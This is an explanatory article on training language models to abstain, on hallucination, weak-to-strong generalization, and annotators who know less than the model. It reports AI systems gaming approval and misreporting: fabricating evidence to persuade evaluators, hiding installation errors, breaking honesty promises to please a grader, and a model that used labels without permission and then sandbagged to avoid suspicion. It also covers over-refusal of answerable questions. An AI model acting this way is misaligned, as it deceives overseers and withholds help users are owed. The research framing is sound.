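Reinforcement learning takes the measurement during training. Whether it encourages abstention depends on three numbers. Let a correct answer earn *c*, a wrong one lose *w*, and an abstention earn *a*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *pc* − (1 − *p*)*w* on average. This is more than *a* when

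$$
p > \frac{a + w}{c + w}
$$

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Chance of being right above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

Giving half a point for abstaining sets the same threshold as deducting one point for errors. A penalty for errors doesn't discourage guessing if abstaining incurs it too. If a correct answer earns 2 and both errors and abstentions earn −3, the threshold is (−3 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0, so any guess with some chance of success is worth making. Kang and colleagues used both of the schemes with rewards of 2 and −3, and their models guessed or abstained on unfamiliar questions as the formula predicts.

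### Errors that begin in pretraining

Scoring answers only as right or wrong sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the hallucination that remains after fine-tuning to this practice. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, first explain why a pretrained model makes errors even if its training text contains none.

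They turn the language model into a classifier that sorts statements into true and false. It labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off, and its test consists half of true statements and half of random false ones. If the classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many false statements:

$$
\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta
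$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_class is the classifier's error rate. *V* and *E* are the sets of valid and false statements. Their ratio is small for facts like birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off and tends to be small after ordinary pretraining. If the classifier gets 10% of cases wrong and the other terms are negligible, at least 20% of the output is false.

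Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how many remain unseen.

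The word "about" reflects a correction that shrinks slowly as the training data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate the formula guarantees is only 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

Hallucination is not inevitable after fine-tuning. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid stating falsehoods by answering only the questions they cover and saying "I don't know" to everything else. It would model ordinary text poorly, but a developer fine-tuning an assistant no longer needs the assistant to model ordinary text well.

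One objection concerns what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of this theory, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. This objection applies less to the 2025 theorem, which works for any division of statements into valid and false. The theorem assumes error-free training text, but real text contains mistakes that a model can copy, so the true error rate should be higher than the bound.

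### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten popular tests that developers use to compare models, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge to score answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fairly good answer containing false claims.

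Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets six more right, and scores 76 while making 24 false statements. The second ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. If each error lost a point, it would score 52 and the first would still score 70.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the existing tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination, which a developer could ignore. Each question would state a confidence target *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with nothing lost for abstaining. Putting this penalty into the formula above gives a threshold of exactly *t*. A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

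Stating the target matters because no single error rate suits every use. A person brainstorming names for a quiz team might accept an answer that is probably right, but a nurse checking a dose needs more certainty. If the question states the target, one model can do well across these uses, and testers can vary the target to see whether the model abstains more as the penalty for wrong answers rises.

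The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper doesn't test it by changing a leaderboard's scoring and measuring how developers respond. Developers can also train with rewards that differ from those in public tests. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a post announcing the research, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 still hallucinated, but significantly less than its predecessors, particularly when reasoning. That improvement came while right-or-wrong tests were still the norm.

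### Do models learn to abstain selectively?

The formula describes the best policy for a model with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right on each question. Training may produce a cruder policy. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, using grade-school maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that varied between runs.

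Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. By the formula, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward when the penalty is 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. With penalties well below that, the trained model abstained on 1–3% of new problems, about as often as before training. With a penalty four times as high, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

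A penalty of 9.4 sets the threshold for answering at 90%, and the model could probably have met it on most of the problems it had solved eight times out of eight. But an average answer lost about 2.1 points, so abstaining was the better choice across the whole set. The model seems to have learned this before it learned to tell easy problems from hard ones. Answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80. After that, every attempt at a problem earned the same reward, so the model had no feedback to help it relearn when to answer.

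This result comes from one small model on one kind of problem. Kang and colleagues did teach models to abstain selectively through reinforcement learning, perhaps because their models had already learned to abstain before it began. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that supervised training on abstentions can help a model decline more of the questions it should, if developers apply it carefully. It also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, especially in larger models.

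The reward for abstaining can also vary by question. *TIAR* (2026) bases it on the model's other attempts at the same question. If *p̂* is the share of those attempts that were right, the reward is 1 − 2*p̂*, so it is 1 when the model always gets the question wrong and −1 when it always gets it right. An earlier method called TruthRL gives 0 for abstaining on any question, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

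This doesn't move the threshold. Answering earns 2*p̂* − 1 on average, so answering and abstaining still earn the same at 50%. It doubles the difference between them on either side of that point and directly penalizes the model for abstaining on questions it can answer. The model still has to attempt some answers, because *p̂* can't be estimated for a question on which it always abstains.

### Refusing too much

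A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, so an evaluation should measure how often a model refuses questions it could have answered, as well as how often it answers falsely. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) gives a model short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA and lets it refuse, then uses a second prompt to force an answer to each question it refused. If a model refuses 30 questions and gets 12 of them right when forced, up to 12 of its refusals withheld a useful answer, though some of the 12 may be lucky guesses.

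R-Tuning can make a model refuse questions that it could answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applied it to Qwen 2.5 7B, and the model's refusal rate rose from 3% to 19%. About 72% of these refusals were justified, but the rest were for questions that the model could answer. The model also refused only 22% of the questions that it should have refused, and guessed at the others.

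Becker and colleagues found the same trade-off when they matched training answers to a model's knowledge. They tested their models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The version that caught the most unanswerable questions also refused most often when asked for biographies. A model can easily catch more unanswerable questions by refusing a lot, so researchers also need to report how many refusals were mistaken.

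A model's ability to abstain can also fail to carry over to new subjects, as happened with the 7-billion-parameter model in the R-Tuning experiment. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore tests Qwen3-14B on confidence thresholds not used in training and on separate question sets. It also compares reinforcement learning with a filter that withholds answers below a calibrated confidence level, since a developer has little reason to retrain a model if the filter works as well.

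When a model doubts some of the claims in a long answer, it would be better to leave them out or mark them as uncertain than to refuse to answer. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Kalai and colleagues' formal definition counts an answer with any false claim as an error. Under that definition, a model that answers only when it is more than 50% likely to be right would refuse to write the biography, even though 19 of the 20 claims would be right on average. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers call for degrees of error and that a model can express doubt in many ways besides "I don't know".

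### What does it mean for a model to know something?

All of these methods treat a model's answers as evidence of what it knows, which can be misleading. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model stores but doesn't express. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions each, such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to every question.

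They defined knowledge by ranking. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$
K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs}}
$$

The score can come from outside the model, for example from the probability it gives to an answer. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is correct. The researchers trained the probe on other questions so it couldn't just memorise the answers.

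One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1%, and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Two correct and four incorrect answers form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probabilities rank three of these pairs correctly, for a *K* of 0.375. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, for a *K* of 1.

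Averaged over the three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. R-Tuning and Llama 3's procedure would both label such a fact as unknown. That is probably right for a model that will answer directly, since a user gains nothing from knowledge the model never outputs, but it would be wrong if better training could get the model to state the fact.

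Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in much stronger models without examining their internals. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each in two ways. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact when given the original text leading up to it. It "knows" the fact only if it can answer four questions about it, two of which reverse the direction. For the fact that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where the band played its first show, and a reverse question asks which band played its first show there.

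GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Rarity reduced recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. It could directly recall 63% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited.

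Letting a model reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts it had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning helped with far fewer of the facts the model hadn't encoded, so the models were probably retrieving stored facts and not just making better guesses. The leading models could recall 10–20% of all the facts only by reasoning first. If a developer measured knowledge from immediate answers and then trained a reasoning model on the resulting "I don't know" labels, the model would learn to decline questions it could have answered by reasoning first.

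These results also complicate Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination. Models get obscure birthdays wrong because they had too few chances to learn them, but more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on the Wikipedia facts were recall failures. However, Wikipedia favours fairly prominent subjects and developers often include it in their training data, so missing knowledge may still cause most errors about a company's internal records or a local footballer. Calderon and colleagues also excluded questions the models did not answer from their accuracy figures, so the figures measure what the models can recall but not whether they abstain when they should.

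To teach a model when to abstain, a developer needs to know how likely the model is to answer correctly with the same reasoning time and search access it will have when people use it. Measuring this takes many samples per question but costs little compared with human annotation. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of testing a leading model on all 2,150 facts at about $500, or 23 cents a fact.

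## What does a model learn from an annotator who knows less than it does?

Tests can show that a model knows more than the people who label its training data, and this will happen more often as models improve. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't correct for the difference. Demonstrations from an annotator who knows less than the model can teach it to hold back what it knows, and that annotator's judgements can reward answers that only look right.

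### Learning to withhold an answer

Gao's argument about overconfident models also applies when the annotator knows less than the model. A model that imitates such an annotator will ask for help, look things up and give up as often as the annotator did, whether or not it needs to. Someone who is bad at mental arithmetic uses a calculator for 23 × 47, so a model trained on that person's work learns to use one too, even if it could write 1,081 straight away. The model may also gather information and then ignore it, and so decide as poorly as the annotator did. Gao thought this was generally less dangerous than making things up, but it wastes resources and can lead people to underestimate the model.

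An "I don't know" label on a question that the model can answer would teach it to withhold information. The label is wrong for the model, even though it may be true of the annotator. Goldberg describes this case, with ChatGPT as the less informed teacher. The Decoder's summary of Schulman's 2023 talk says that training on incorrect answers can also cause a model to withhold information. This is odd if taken literally, because a demonstration that names Sydney as the capital of Australia teaches a model that knows better to say Sydney.

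Suppose a model can answer 100 questions, and an annotator writes a demonstration for each but knows only 70 of the answers. For the other 30, the annotator writes "I don't know". What the model learns from these 30 demonstrations depends on whether it can predict which questions get that response.

If the 30 gaps fall at random, the loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 30% on every question, matching the annotator's rate, as in the birthplace example. When the developer samples from this model, it responds "I don't know" to about 30 questions in 100, even though it can answer them all. If the developer always takes the most probable response instead, the model answers every question, because the right answer has a probability of 70%.

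Now suppose the 30 gaps are exactly the chemistry questions in the set, because the annotator never studied chemistry. The model can bring the loss close to zero by abstaining on chemistry and answering everything else, so taking its most probable response no longer recovers the missing answers. It will probably decline new chemistry questions as well, having learned to abstain on the subject the annotator didn't know.

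### Twelve capital cities

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, produced this kind of withholding experimentally, although they used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations and AI judges instead of people. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and saying "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges had no answer key, so they estimated the probability that each answer was correct and accepted it if that probability reached a threshold the researchers chose.

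A judge based on Qwen3.5 9B accepted so many wrong answers at a low threshold that the models never learned to abstain. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Answers now had to score above 0.98, so the judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it scored at 0.96.

Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training questions. After training, it refused to name 98% of them, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused, so it had stopped using knowledge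 that it still had.

Yue and Vance tested whether the 12 verdicts were responsible by copying AI judges' decisions onto the training questions and then changing only those 12 by hand.

| Strictness of the copied judge | Capitals refused with all 12 answers accepted | Capitals refused with all 12 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 5% | 90% |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 31% | 97% |

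At the stricter setting, rejecting four of the 12 was enough to make Llama refuse 85% of the capitals. Llama also refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. The judges were only somewhat more doubtful about former states than about present-day ones, but Llama generalized that into a rule about the whole category.

A developer could easily miss this because the totals are nearly the same. Models trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often withheld 26.6. Only a breakdown by kind of question shows that one category has almost disappeared. A majority vote of five AI judges still removed 85% of that category for one model and 95% for the other, because the judges rejected many of the same answers.

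The judge mostly knew these capitals, so the experiment is closer to an annotator who rejects anything they can't confirm than to a pure case of a teacher who knows less. Such an annotator would probably reject correct answers in the fields they know least, the same pattern that caused the harm here.

False rejections can also destroy knowledge. In one dataset, the answer key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because their wording didn't match. Four of six Qwen models trained with that key learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

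Yue and Vance avoided most of the withholding by removing the outside judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only abstention. Models trained this way scored only 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than those trained with a real answer key, and withheld only 9–11% of the capitals of former states that they had known. The method fails where a model is consistently wrong. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen's answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 samples agreed, and training it this way produced a score 3.4 points lower than training it with the answer key.

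### Which mistakes does a model copy?

A model can't learn a pattern from random mistakes. Suppose an annotator labels statements as true or false and gets 20% wrong at random. The model minimises its loss by giving the correct label a probability of 80%, so with enough examples its most probable label is always right, and the model is more accurate than the annotator. Now suppose the annotator gets every long statement wrong and every short one right. The error rate could still be 20%, but the model can predict these errors from the length of the statement, and it lowers its loss by repeating them.

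Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers, so its errors followed no pattern. After the models were trained, it accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions, because they had memorised which mistakes earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35–36% of their wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance.

Random errors weaken the training signal, and a small dataset may not contain enough correct labels to outweigh them. Annotators' mistakes are rarely random, though. People get things wrong because a subject is unfamiliar, a text is long, or a false belief is common, and a model can detect all of these conditions.

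### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI asked how well people could train models much more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the annotator's place. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
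2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}
$$

A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In a side experiment on recognising photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap, a PGR of about 0.42.

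The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence in the student's own predictions: nearly 80% |
| First move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
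| Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training on the text of the answers: 10–20 points more |

The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already has a good grasp of many tasks, so the labels only need to show which task to do. The results were worst for predicting preferences between chatbot answers, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models far beyond human ability.

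The confidence method replaces each weak label with a blend of that label and the student's own prediction:

$$
\text{target} = (1 - \alpha)\, y_{\text{weak}} + \alpha\, y_{\text{own}}
$$

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction, rose to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. If the teacher labels a statement false (0) and the student predicts true (1), the training target is then 0.75, which is closer to the student's prediction than to the teacher's label. Training on these mixed targets raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher labelled data for the largest student. The method works only if the student is usually right when the two disagree, and it slightly hurt the performance of smaller students.

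### Why the student might still copy its teacher

Training on weak labels rewards the student for matching them, so a student with unlimited data should eventually match them perfectly and end with a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen on the preference task. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 points, but finding the peak required correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

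They also varied the kind of errors the teacher made but kept the number the same. When the student could reproduce the teacher's reasoning exactly, it barely improved on the teacher. When the errors were random, it was much more accurate than its labels. With a mixture of the two, the student didn't learn the random errors and was about as accurate as the teacher without them.

An even simpler change nearly eliminated the benefit. The researchers added a sentence to each question stating whether the teacher had labeled the proposed answer as correct. The student could then easily predict the teacher's labels, and it mostly copied them. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method.

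Pretraining on human writing may make language models very good at predicting human mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no similar training on the mistakes of small models, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. The experiment may therefore make learning from a weaker teacher look easier than learning from people would be.

Burns and colleagues' second objection is that people have already discussed many of these tasks online, so the students may have seen good human answers during pretraining. A model with abilities beyond any person's would have no such examples. The photograph experiment partly addresses this objection because the stronger models had learned from images without labels, but it still used tasks that people do well.

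PGR also doesn't measure whether fine-tuning improved the student, because it compares the student with its teacher rather than with the student's own performance before fine-tuning. On chess, some large models trained by much weaker teachers did worse than models of the same size with no fine-tuning. A developer who knew only that the student had beaten its teacher would miss this.

Using only questions that annotators can answer reliably doesn't always solve the problem either. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On the study's language tasks, however, large models trained on easy examples often did well on examples of all difficulties.

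Later theory partly supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error and calibration in classification. The bounds depend heavily on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is, and they imply that training too much on its labels leads to overfitting. For a different kind of task, the paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the student can beat the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The 2026 result on the 12 capitals is a practical warning, because the student's errors were more extreme than its teacher's.

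### Approval and correctness

An annotator can approve an answer that they couldn't have written, so judgements can take a model further than demonstrations. But they can also approve a wrong answer. Let *c* be the share of a model's answers that are correct and *q* the chance that a wrong answer passes. If annotators approve every correct answer, then

$$
\text{approval} = c + (1 - c)\,q
$$

Compare two versions of a model.

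| | Correct | Wrong answers that pass | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 60% | 30% | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72 |
| Persuasive version | 58% | 60% | 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.60 = 0.83 |

Training that maximises approval favours the persuasive version, even though that version is wrong more often. The share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 17% to 30%.

The formula also implies that the incentive to persuade is strongest on the tasks the model is least able to do. Raising *c* by one percentage point adds 1 − *q* points of approval, and raising *q* by one point adds 1 − *c*. For the plain version, a point of correctness adds 0.7 points and a point of persuasion adds only 0.4, so training favors persuasion only if it is easier to learn. On a harder task, where the model is right 20% of the time and 30% of its errors pass, a point of correctness still adds 0.7, but a point of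 persuasion adds 0.8.

Annotators also reject some correct answers. The Decoder quotes Schulman as saying that RLHF depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and reports that he worries a good prediction about the future may sound unconvincing at first. If annotators approve 50% of the correct answers to a question and 60% of the wrong ones, a model that has learned the correct answer will get less approval, on average, for giving it than for giving a wrong one.

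### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval has this effect on human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could measure the evaluators' mistakes.

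The researchers trained the reading model, based on Llama 2 7B, with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they based the reward on how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The full set averaged 34 tests.

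The researchers then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten. Both groups judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
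|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and in the first, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

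Before training, the reading model sometimes made up irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had fabricated. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

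As a check, the researchers trained models to maximise actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the problem.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The training program cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good. In their own runs with this code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

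They repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the whole passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They report on ICLR Blogposts that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, so access to the whole passage accounts for most of the improvement.

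Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because a person with little time can't check a long source either.

The second point is reasonable. An annotator who can't check an answer is the case that matters here. But in the original experiment, the model usually couldn't find the answer either, so making a bad argument sound better was almost the only way to earn more reward. In the formula, *c* was stuck near 50% and only *q* could rise. The experiment shows what training does under those conditions, not how often ordinary RLHF produces the same result.

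The programming result is stronger, but it also has faults. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's prompt, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study for either task. They accept that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how much this experiment shows about the size of the effect.

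### Flattery, confidence and hidden work

Besides making false claims, a model can win approval for flawed answers by sounding assertive or by being sycophantic, which means flattering users or agreeing with them. Wen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2023) for the first finding and Sharma and colleagues (2023) for the second. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, training a model to be helpful also made it more sycophantic. Their test of whether the model could mislead people was less natural, because they instructed it to deceive.

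A persuasive style could spread to new questions more easily than a particular false claim, such as a wrong date, because a confident tone can help with every question. When a judge in Yue and Vance's experiments accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly repeated it only for that question. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

Annotators may also see only part of what a model has done. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, a researcher at Berkeley, describes two problems this can cause, deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, an agent makes its work look better than it is. Suppose an AI agent installs software and an annotator reads only its log. If one installation in five fails and the log shows the error, the annotator approves 80% of the work. An agent that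 hides the error messages gets 100% approval, even though just as many installations fail.

Overjustification is the opposite problem. An agent might do the job well but then spend extra time producing evidence of this for the annotator, even when the user would rather have the result sooner. More effort from the annotator wouldn't fix either problem if the log leaves out the information they need.

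### Models that follow the grader

As well as learning what usually wins approval, a model could work out what its grader wants in each case. This is normally hard to detect, because the grader and the developer usually want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for it in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

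The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made two copies of each snapshot and gave them conflicting beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents, which described company leaders who valued honesty and a grader that rewarded completing tasks. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

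In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. It had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. The main effect was therefore that it became honest once it believed the grader would reward honesty.

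A second test used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and company leaders as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some sets than others. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the model's behaviour changed much less during training. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

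The grader in these documents was an automated program, not a person, and the snapshots weren't the public version of o3. But the result is still relevant to annotators who know less than the model, because a model that follows its grader's preferences has a reason to satisfy the grader's mistaken beliefs as well as the correct ones.

### Do these results apply to the models of 2026?

Newer models have shown signs of the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A Claude Mythos model accessed the correct labels for a task without permission, then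 deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These examples don't show how often the released versions mislead users.

Yue and Vance cite two 2026 papers that provide some further support. In both, models trained against AI judges learned to give wrong answers that judges without an answer key would accept.

The numbers from the older experiments are a poor guide to current models. The 2024 evaluators judged answers from 7-billion-parameter models, which were often wrong and could gain little approval by attempting correct answers. A stronger model can earn approval on most questions by answering correctly. If it is right 95% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accept adds only 0.05 points to its approval rate, so training on ordinary questions rewards persuasiveness only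 slightly.

Companies, however, pay experts to find tasks that leading models fail, so *c* is lower in the training data that people judge than it is for ordinary questions. The work is also longer, so an expert reviewing a legal memo may be less likely to catch a mistake than a student was to find a bug in a short program. But experts know more than the evaluators in the 2024 study and usually have hours instead of minutes, which should reduce *q*. Repeating that study with a 2026 model, expert annotators and complete documents would show which effect is larger.

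Automatic checks remove the annotator's approval from the reward, but predictable mistakes remain a problem. An expert who repeatedly makes the same mistake in answer keys could teach the model to avoid a whole class of correct answers, as the strict judges did with the capitals of former states.

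## What helps annotators judge work they could not do themselves?

Every aid for annotators depends on an answer being easier to check than to produce. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can check that 89 times 97 is 8,633. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments from his time at OpenAI, Leike (2024) suggests that if judging is easier than doing, and an AI assistant makes judging easier still, people might be able to supervise work well beyond their own ability. Someone also has to check the assistant's advice, but that should be even easier.

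Often, only part of the work is easier to check than to do. Confirming a mistake can be quick once someone has pointed it out, but confirming that there are no mistakes may take as long as doing the task. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating AI judges, checked errors that AI judges had flagged in records of agents at work. They skipped every record without a flag, because reviewing those would have meant doing the original, slower task themselves. Their labels therefore measure how often a flag is right, but not how many errors the skipped records contain.

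### Testing an aid without an answer key

An aid is hard to test on the tasks it is meant for, because the correct answers aren't available. "Sandwiching" tests it on questions that experts can answer and the test subjects can't, using a model whose ability lies between the two groups. The non-experts answer with the help of the model and the aid, and the experts then grade the results. If the aid works for the non-experts, it might later work for experts who supervise a model more capable than they are.

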